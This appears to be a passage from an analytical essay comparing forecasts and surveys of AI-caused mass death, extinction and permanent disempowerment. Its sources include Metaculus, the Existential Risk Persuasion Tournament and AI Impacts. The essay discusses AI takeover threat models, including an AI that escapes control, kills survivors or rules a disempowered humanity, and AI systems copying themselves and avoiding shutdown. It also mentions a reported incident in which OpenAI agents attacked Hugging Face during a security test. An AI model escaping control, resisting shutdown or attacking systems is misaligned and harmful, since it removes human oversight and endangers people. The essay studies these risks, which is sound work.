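The September 2023 and October 2025 figures are compatible with an extinction forecast of 1 percent, so the higher threshold can explain the whole gap on those dates. The October 2024 figures conflict with that forecast, because the extinction risk from AI alone would be about twice the forecast for all causes combined.

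This reconciliation depends on the 22 to 29 percent being right for AI. The question covers a population collapse from any cause, but after a collapse caused by an AI system, that system might still be trying to kill the survivors. If two thirds of AI near-extinctions ended in extinction, the October 2025 figures would imply a 1.9 percent chance of extinction from AI, and the conflict would return.

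The 2100 deadline explains little of the gap. Metaculus forecasters who assumed that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction before 2300 expected the last human to die in about 2046, and gave a three in four chance of extinction by 2086. By their estimates, such an extinction would therefore probably happen before the deadline.

Two other Metaculus questions are harder to square with a 1 percent chance of extinction from all causes. In October 2025, 76 forecasters answering lbiii's question gave a 2 percent chance that AI alone would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. Because the thresholds differ slightly, the two medians could both be right if, in at least half of those cases, some of the survivors lasted until 2100, which would be hard for so small a group. Even then, every other cause would have to add almost nothing to the risk of extinction.

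The clearer contradiction involves will_aldred's question about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI arrives, because it uses the same threshold. The median was 2 percent in October 2025. By about June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in early 2033 and gave a 75 percent chance that it would exist by mid-2041. Given that timing, a 2 percent chance of extinction within five years of AGI implies at least a 1.5 percent chance of extinction by 2100, before counting other causes or later AI disasters. Metaculus showed both medians as whole numbers, so rounding could account for a small part of the difference, but a consistent forecaster could not hold all these views as stated.

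Each individual forecaster may still be consistent, though. About 1,800 people have answered the general extinction question, but fewer than a hundred have answered each of the AI questions, and people who seek out questions about AI disasters may be more worried than average. The scoring problem described earlier may also lower the answers on extinction.

The medians also don't show that a minority of forecasters gave much higher estimates. When 70 forecasters had answered will_aldred's question in October 2024, the median was 1 percent but the mean was 13.2 percent. For the mean to be that high when half of the group answered 1 percent or less, the other half must have averaged about 25 percent or more. On jzima's question, the Metaculus median was 1 percent in January 2025, but a quarter of the forecasters gave human extinction before 2100 a chance of 8 percent or more.

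## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more considered forecasts than those on Metaculus, where anyone can answer a question in a few seconds without explaining the answer. It selected 169 participants, who worked on the questions from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but that can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

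Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them into online teams of either superforecasters or experts, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had 59 questions, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them. Each team wrote a shared page that set out the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points on which members still disagreed.

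Participants could win money by writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, they could also win money by predicting the others' forecasts, under the reciprocal scoring described earlier. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued for a new design in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

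### The forecasts

Hadshar reports these medians for AI, with catastrophe again meaning more than 10 percent of humans dead within five years and extinction meaning fewer than 5,000 left alive:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
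| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts gave catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times. The superforecasters placed about a third of the catastrophe risk before 2050 but only about a twelfth of the extinction risk, so they seem to have thought that killing everyone would take much more advanced AI. The AI experts placed roughly two fifths of both risks before 2050.

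For other causes, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the rest because the organisers asked about pathogens only once, in a survey after the main tournament, with no team debate. They left pathogens out of the main tournament because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

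Participants forecast the total risk from all causes separately. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the five listed causes of extinction add up to 0.47 percent, less than half of their 1 percent total. Medians don't have to add up, and participants may have had other dangers in mind, but some may also have written "1 percent" because it felt like a suitably small number. For catastrophe, the listed causes account for most of the total, adding up to 8 percent out of 9.

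Experts across all fields gave catastrophe from any cause a 20 percent chance by 2100 and extinction a 6 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute adds that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. The ratios between the two groups' estimates, at least for extinction, are similar for both risks. The experts' figure for AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. For nuclear extinction, a commenter under the announcement gives the experts' median as 0.55 percent, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure.

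The experts may have been more pessimistic in general, with AI only the most visible case. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Williams reports that the median expert expected humans to die out around the year 6261 and the median superforecaster around the year 15,000. The experts gave a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2080, which roughly matches their 6 percent for 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2250.

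Despite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only once, in the final survey, when they had to allocate $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes.

### Reasons for and against extinction

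Many of the arguments that Hadshar collects from the team pages are about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. Teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and whether safety research would keep up. Other arguments are about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the sceptical ones often cite where people live. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, which is itself twice as many survivors as the extinction threshold allows. An AI system would have to search for them deliberately, with great effort, after it had defeated everyone who could stop it.

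Another team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote communities in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it. Other sceptics expected the world's armed forces, including submarine crews, to fight back. A few thought that an AI would prefer to control humans and use them, or that it would look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful.

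The raccoon argument applies only to an AI that kills people because they are a threat. Participants with higher forecasts also described systems that would kill as a side effect, by using up resources humans need or by changing the environment to suit machines. Then the remote communities, and probably the raccoons, would die without the AI ever looking for them. Some participants also answered the point about logistics directly, saying that an AI more capable than humans could develop technologies nobody has yet imagined. This possibility is hard to rule out and equally hard to assign a probability.

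Astral Codex Ten infers from the medians that the forecasters must have expected many AI catastrophes to leave survivors, and suggests three ways this could happen. Humans might fight an AI and win. An AI with no plans of its own might help terrorists make a pathogen. Or an AI might defeat humanity but let people live. The third is an AI takeover, and possibly permanent disempowerment, but the tournament's extinction forecasts exclude it, and its catastrophe forecasts include it only if more than a tenth of humanity dies.

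### How much of the disagreement was about timing?

The groups might have differed mainly because the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later. To test this, the organisers ran a survey after the tournament in which participants assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among superforecasters who took the survey, and from 2 to 6 percent among AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for AI experts.

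The experts' median estimate for 2100 was about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and still six times as high when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about what AGI would do after it arrived. For 2200, the experts' median was only a little over twice as high, so some superforecasters may have agreed about the danger but expected it to take longer.

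These results are less certain because of the later question's wording. The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, but the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" and named no cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent. Read literally, their later answer could mean that AGI made no difference to that total. Most of them probably had AI in mind, given what the question told them to assume, but the medians don't show whether they did.

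### Why did so few people change their minds?

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the two groups after months of debate, which the organisers had hoped would bring them closer together. The institute says that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation. People who weighed evidence as probability theory requires should have changed each other's views at least a little. The participants' behaviour makes more sense, they argue, if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing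 result was further off. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

The first finding need not indicate a problem with the forecasts, because someone who thinks AI will be manageable for several years but catastrophic in fifty should give moderate short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second finding is harder to explain, because these participants had spent months reading the others' arguments.

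Participants often blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted at length on Astral Codex Ten that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causes, and he referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

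In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They describe their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant wanted to arrange calls and doubted that comment threads could settle anything so complicated. The failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that better arguments could not have changed people's minds.

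The medians also don't show how far apart individuals can be. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

### Did the best judges of other people worry less?

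Participants who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group on this measure with the whole group:

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100, everyone | Catastrophe by 2100, top fifth | Extinction by 2100, everyone | Extinction by 2100, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

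In both groups, the extinction estimate falls by a larger factor than the catastrophe estimate. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the distant future, the headline medians are too high, especially for extinction. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters were also better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's opinions because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

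The pattern could also arise if participants were equally skilled. People tend to assume that others think as they do. If every participant had assumed this, those whose own forecasts were closest to the medians would have scored best, and those with very high forecasts would have scored badly whether or not they were right about AI. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation well.

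### Objections to the sample and the date

About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement. The organisers had advertised on the movement's forum with a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that asked interested people about their views on existential risk. The experts' median estimate for AI is therefore probably higher than a random sample of AI researchers would have given.

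But the movement's influence can't explain all of the experts' pessimism. They put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55 percent, more than five times the 0.1 percent that Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, gave for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. His estimate should have been the higher one, since it covers a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. The selection problem also affects how high the AI forecasts are more obviously than it affects the drop from catastrophe to extinction. That drop was between fourfold and sixfold in both groups.

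McCluskey also questioned how much the experts knew about AI. He believed he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers had two analysts classify applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. This could identify people who had published on AI risk, but it didn't ensure that they knew how to build AI systems.

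Another commenter says that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. At those rates, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters of the original 169 people would have remained, so by the end the superforecasters would have heard mostly from each other. The commenter thinks that joining such an odd project was a bigger step for an expert than for a superforecaster, and that the experts who joined were probably unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, and one participant reported staying partly because of having made a commitment and wanting the money.

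A more obvious weakness is the age of the forecasts. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that one forecast had already failed. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leak. Over roughly the same year, the Metaculus community's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 percent. If the superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have reached about 5 percent.

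Astral Codex Ten doubts that the participants would have moved so far. Most of them already expected AGI by 2100, so news that it might come sooner did not change their main disagreement. When the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, they mostly stood by their forecasts. But those few answers, given six months after ChatGPT's release, can't show what the whole group would say after several more years of progress.

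### What the short-run questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, if each date counts as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the chances they gave to what actually happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

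| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favoured the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four results. The evidence is closer to one or two independent results than to four. That is still much stronger than the 1.03 to 1 that survival until 2100 would provide.

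The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have expected less technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on carbon capture but less accurate on AI. They also gave a 3 percent chance that a space colony able to sustain life would exist by 2100, compared with the experts' 12.5 percent.

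The typical individual forecaster in the tournament did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the formula that extended the trend.

Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. This removes much of the reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the experts' 3 percent, since the argument for superforecasters rests on their forecasting record. It doesn't support the experts' figure either.

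*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, objects more broadly that no validated model supports such numbers, and that forecasters who want to influence policy must be able to justify them to the public. The tournament's team pages partly provide that justification, but they can't provide the validation, and the accuracy check didn't either.

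The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a good reason to raise their estimate, though probably not to the experts' level. If they were wrong only about how soon AGI would arrive, their estimate would probably have been about 1 percent, the answer they gave in the follow-up survey. The rest of the gap between them and the experts depends on whether AGI would kill nearly everyone, which none of the 38 resolved questions tested.

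## Do recent surveys of AI researchers ask about death or about loss of control?

The tournament's participants forecast deaths. More widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Its best-known question asks how likely further progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a single answer covers both death and loss of control.

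AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction and disempowerment together. Journalists often leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

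### What a merged answer tells us about deaths

Extinction leaves nobody to be disempowered, so the two outcomes can't both be the final one. A consistent person's answer is therefore a sum:

P(merged) = P(extinction) + P(permanent disempowerment)

A person who gives a merged answer of 10 percent could put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 10 percent. If nobody's extinction estimate is higher than their merged answer, the group's median and mean extinction estimates can't be higher than its merged median and mean.

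A survey answer that combines extinction with loss of control gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of mass death, because it leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers and includes takeovers that kill nobody.

AI Impacts could avoid the problem by asking three questions:

1. What is the probability that AI will cause the death of more than 10 percent of humans within a five-year period before 2100?
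2. What is the probability that AI will cause the death of every human before 2100?
3. What is the probability that, before 2100, humans will permanently lose control over their future because of AI, but not die out?

Two people who give the same merged answer for that period could answer these very differently:

| Question | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | 10% |
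| More than 10% of humans dead | 1% | 29% |
| Every human dead | 1% | 9% |
| Humans alive but permanently disempowered | 9% | 1% |

If things go wrong, Person A mostly expects AI to take over without killing people. Person B thinks AI could well cause a disaster that humanity recovers from, and that a worse one would probably kill everyone. Adding the answers on extinction and disempowerment gives the merged figure, so the only drawback of splitting the question is that it takes more of the respondents' time. An organiser who also wanted to know how likely a takeover would be to kill billions but leave survivors would need a fourth question.

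Respondents can also interpret the word "similarly" differently, so answers that look comparable may refer to different sets of outcomes. A respondent who thinks nothing short of extinction could be as severe will leave out disempowerment almost entirely, while another may count a comfortable life under AI government.

### Three versions of the question in 2023

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Each received one of three versions of the merged question, according to the journal version of the results (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The general version gave no cause beyond AI advances and had no deadline. Another asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and a third set a limit of 100 years.

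| Version | Answers | Median | Share who answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the general version was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. IFLScience reported the 5 percent medians as means, which made researchers look much less worried on average.

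Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Someone might also use an obedient AI system to kill everyone. The question about loss of control should therefore have received lower answers than the general question, but it received slightly higher ones. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

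In the control version, loss of control is the cause. Permanent disempowerment is also a loss of control, but as an outcome. An AI system that escapes human control could kill everyone or leave everyone alive. All three versions combine extinction and disempowerment in one phrase, so comparing them shows how much the cause and the deadline affect the answers, but not how respondents divided their answers between death and survival.

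Every participant also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such AI would exist, they divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent. Because this is close to the answers to the merged question, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment.

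The medians support that reading better than the means do. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent for the general version of the merged question. Some respondents may think disempowerment is likely but classify it as "on balance bad", in which case their merged answers would be mostly about survival. But dividing 100 percent among five options could also have lowered the highest answers.

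The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median for the same outcome was 2 percent, and a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". A respondent who considers permanent AI rule as bad as nuclear war could agree with that statement without expecting any deaths, even though its wording suggests mass death.

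### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. For the general version of the question about extinction or disempowerment, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2 percent. Fifty-one percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account, gives a median of 10 percent for the pooled answers.

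The median for the general version thus doubled in a little over a year, but a few changed answers can cause a jump that large because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5 and 10. Across the three versions, the share of answers that were at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent by the end of 2024. That small increase was enough to move the median to 10 percent, while the mean for the general version rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

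The respondents' median estimate for extinction was therefore at most 10 percent, and their mean at most 18.3 percent. At most 51 percent of them would have given extinction a chance of 10 percent or more. The true figures could all be far lower. Portfolio similarly warns that the researchers were not giving a probability of human extinction alone.

The survey comes closer to separating death from loss of control when it asks how much concern various scenarios deserve. In 2023, one scenario was an AI system with badly set goals that causes a catastrophe, for instance by developing and using powerful weapons. Another was AI systems with the wrong goals that become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 answers, 46 percent of researchers thought a powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43 percent thought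 so of an AI that causes a catastrophe.

Researchers seem about equally concerned about the two scenarios, but they may not consider them equally likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent may be concerned about a scenario because it is probable or because it would be terrible. A researcher who thinks a bloodless takeover is five times as likely as a massacre, but a massacre would be five times as bad, might reasonably give both the same rating.

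AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10 percent responded. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The answers are also old for a survey published in 2026 and predate that summer's incidents, including one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test.

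### The merged question outside the surveys of researchers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, so the gap between these answers and those of AI researchers has several possible explanations. The answers also don't show whether the audience was more worried about dying or about losing control.

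In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general version of the question to 241 large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The corresponding range for researchers in the 2023 survey was 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If Kauk is right, their median partly repeats earlier human estimates, so it is not an independent check on them.

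Kauk also prompted the models to choose the most likely cause from four options, and 88 percent of the answers were loss of control over AI. That answer again concerns how the disaster would start, and the models could produce it whether they had been trained on stories in which everyone dies or stories in which AI systems govern the survivors.

Surveys of AI safety specialists also commonly combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

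These people work on existential risk, and many presumably chose that work because they considered the risk high. Their question was also looser than the AI Impacts one, because it neither required disempowerment to be as severe as extinction nor named AI as the cause. One respondent thought complete extinction would be hard to cause and attributed most of their estimate to indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Others may have counted a permanent human dictatorship that used AI to stay in power. Most attendees wanted the field to put more resources into preventing such a dictatorship.

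The respondents' comments draw distinctions that a merged figure leaves out. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if carefully considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third doubted that the term had a clear meaning, given how little control most people already have over their time.

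The group's median estimate for extinction from all causes therefore can't be higher than 25 percent, and it may be much lower. The only direct evidence of how anyone divided their answer comes from one person, who put extinction below 10 percent.

### What the sceptics and the worried agreed on

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, using a narrower definition of existential catastrophe. It counted only extinction or a collapse of civilisation that met the million-year test described earlier. This excludes a future in which humanity prospers under AI rule, which some respondents to the AI Impacts survey may have included.

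This definition is much closer to a count of deaths, though it still isn't one. It is met if either the population falls below 1 million or world output falls below $1 trillion a year. The first would mean that more than 99.98 percent of today's humans had died or left no descendants. The second is less demanding, because a billion people who each produced $900 worth of goods a year would meet it.

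The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested the 11 people in the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said that arguments from the project had not caused these changes.

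The two groups' estimates were much closer on a separate question about the next thousand years, which included large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent, a third higher. On the narrow question, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'.

The institute changed the period and the list of outcomes at the same time, so the two results don't show which change did more to close the gap. The period clearly mattered. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

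The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because people could reach 30 or 40 percent by counting different outcomes at different times. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of extinction or collapse this century, which could account for about half of its 40 percent. The sceptics gave those outcomes almost no chance before 2100, so nearly all of their 30 percent must come from later centuries or from milder outcomes, including a world in which people live but are miserable. Their 30 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill a large share of humanity.

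One of several reasons the institute lists for the remaining disagreement bears directly on the difference between mass death and extinction. The groups disagreed about whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents.

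Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group discovering that AI systems have dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top questions about such events to narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 1.2 points.

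### Public polls and newer expert panels

Members of the public have answered separate questions about destruction and control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News poll of 1,770 American adults, which YouGov conducted in October 2025. Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least 10 percent of respondents therefore considered loss of control likely without saying the same of destruction.

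The poll doesn't measure how likely the public thinks extinction is. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20 percent to one person and 70 percent to another, and "destroy humanity" could mean the death of everyone, the end of civilisation or something vaguer. The title of the SmarterArticles piece nonetheless presents the 53 percent as a measure of fear of extinction.

Some recent expert studies cover harm on a much smaller scale, or don't specify its form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, within five years unless safeguards improve. Several hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion while killing far fewer than a million people,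 so the 10 percent estimate could reflect financial losses alone. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 percent included the centralisation of power, which suggests that deaths were only part of their concern.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. A "major risk" need not involve deaths, and a researcher can find a risk plausible while giving it a low probability.

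None of these questions produces separate estimates for mass death and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask about more specific outcomes. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This question covers loss of freedom to human rulers and does not include deaths.

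In late spring 2026, the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. The answers are about mass death, but they don't show how much of the risk the forecasters attributed to extinction.

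## How much does the extinction bar lower the estimates?

Dividing a forecast for catastrophe by the forecast for extinction from the same cause gives the factor by which the estimate drops when the bar rises. The factor is the conditional extinction probability turned upside down, so a factor of 5 means a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone. These are the factors for the tiered forecasts, all for dates around 2100:

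| Forecast | Lower bar | Upper bar | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 1 billion dead | Nobody alive | 1 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Metaculus, weighted by track record, September 2023 | 10% dead | 95% dead | 1.8 | 48 | 22 | – |
| Metaculus, community, October 2024 to late 2025 | 10% dead | 95% dead | 1.5 to 4.5 | 20 | 13 | – |
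| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 10% dead | Under 5,000 alive | 5.6 | 54 | 80 | 556 |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 10% dead | Under 5,000 alive | 4 | – | – | – |

AI has the smallest factor in every row that allows a comparison. The factor for nuclear war was about ten times AI's in both the 2008 survey and the tournament, though the two groups of forecasters had little else in common. The large factors are less precise than they look, because they come from dividing by very small, rounded numbers. Metaculus's 0.06 percent for nuclear near-extinction could have been anything from 0.055 to 0.065 percent before rounding, so the factor could be between 44 and 52.

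### Thresholds, people and dates

The Metaculus series goes only as far as 95 percent of people dying, so its factors should be smaller than the tournament's. Metaculus gives a 22 to 29 percent chance that the survivors would then die out. Adjusting for this raises its 2023 factor for AI from 1.8 to between 6 and 8, slightly above the superforecasters' 5.6. The different threshold can therefore explain the whole gap between the Metaculus and superforecaster factors for AI.

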